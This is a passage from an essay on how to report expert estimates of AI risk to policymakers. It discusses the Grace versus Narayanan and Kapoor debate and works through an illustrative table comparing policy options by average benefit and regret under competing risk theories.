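The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. In the FAQ, which came after the essay, Grace says the survey's forecasts are rough estimates and that the best response is often urgent further analysis rather than action on the exact figures. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful. But they say policymakers should ignore surveys that publish only combined figures, while Grace thinks such surveys show at least that many researchers are not confident that AI will be safe.

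Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. In a comment on the essay, one reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do well if the risk is high. The same reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would increase it. The objection is fair, because requiring every policy to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible rules out policies that are worthwhile only if the risk is high. That is an odd result for people who say we can't know how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. People can accept or reject that political principle whatever they think of the probabilities.

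Another reader asked what the probability of disaster refers to. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on human choices, so scientists can calculate the danger if nobody intervenes. But companies make AI systems more controllable as a normal part of developing them, so there is no obvious "no action" case to compare a safety policy with. An expert who estimates 5% might be assuming a lot of successful safety work or almost none. Estimates of the risk with and without a particular policy would be more useful for deciding whether to adopt it.

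### Three ways of reporting

The example of the equally weighted high-risk and low-risk theories shows how much the form of a report matters. Suppose the government can do nothing or adopt one of three policies. The first is to impose the restriction from the earlier example immediately. The second is to run a test and impose the restriction only if the result favors the high-risk theory. The chance of such a result is 70% if the high-risk theory is correct and 20% if the low-risk theory is, as in Ruth and Karl's rerun of the deception test. The third is to pay for better security for AI systems, which would also prevent ordinary theft.

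The table gives invented figures for the net benefit of each option, where one unit is the value of removing one percentage point of risk. Regret is the difference between an option's net benefit and that of the best option under the theory that turns out to be correct.

| Option | High-risk theory | Low-risk theory | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | +7 | −3 | +2 | 3.5 |
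| Test first, then decide | +4.9 | −0.6 | +2.15 | 2.1 |
| Better security | +2 | +0.5 | +1.25 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

If the government reports one figure, it will announce a risk of about 10%. That is easy to quote and to compare from year to year, but it doesn't help anyone choose between these options.

Reporting a figure for each theory, 20% and 0.1%, shows the disagreement and stops readers from thinking that experts agreed on 10%. But it doesn't show that the restriction helps only under the first theory. The range from 0.1% to 20% also isn't a margin of error, since both theories could be wrong.

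A table of policies is the most useful of the three forms for making a decision, and it takes the most work. Someone has to estimate what each policy would achieve under each theory and put a value on the costs. Others may dispute those judgments, and an analyst could choose them to favor one option.

Even with the table, people can disagree about what counts as an acceptable result under each theory. Better security is the only option that beats doing nothing under both, so only it meets Narayanan and Kapoor's criterion. But if the high-risk theory is correct, security does 5 units worse than restricting now. Someone who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose to run the test first, as would someone who goes by the average. Knutti similarly recommends climate policies that hold up under different possible futures and that governments can adjust as evidence comes in.

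The result for testing first assumes that waiting does no harm. If the delay did more than 0.15 units of harm on average, restricting now would have the higher average. People who accept the high-risk theory may well think the delay would do far more harm than that.

An analyst can let readers choose their own weights for the theories by reporting the weights at which the best choice changes. For anyone who goes by the average, better security is best if the high-risk theory has a weight below 27.5%, testing first is best from 27.5% to about 53%, and restricting now is best above that. A minister doesn't need to know whether the weight is 35% or 45%, because testing first is best in both cases.

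Survey teams could collect some of the information for such a table. They would have to ask each respondent to estimate the risk with and without a particular policy, and to answer a few questions about how AI works. They could then calculate each person's expected reduction in risk before averaging, and publish the results separately for people with different theories.
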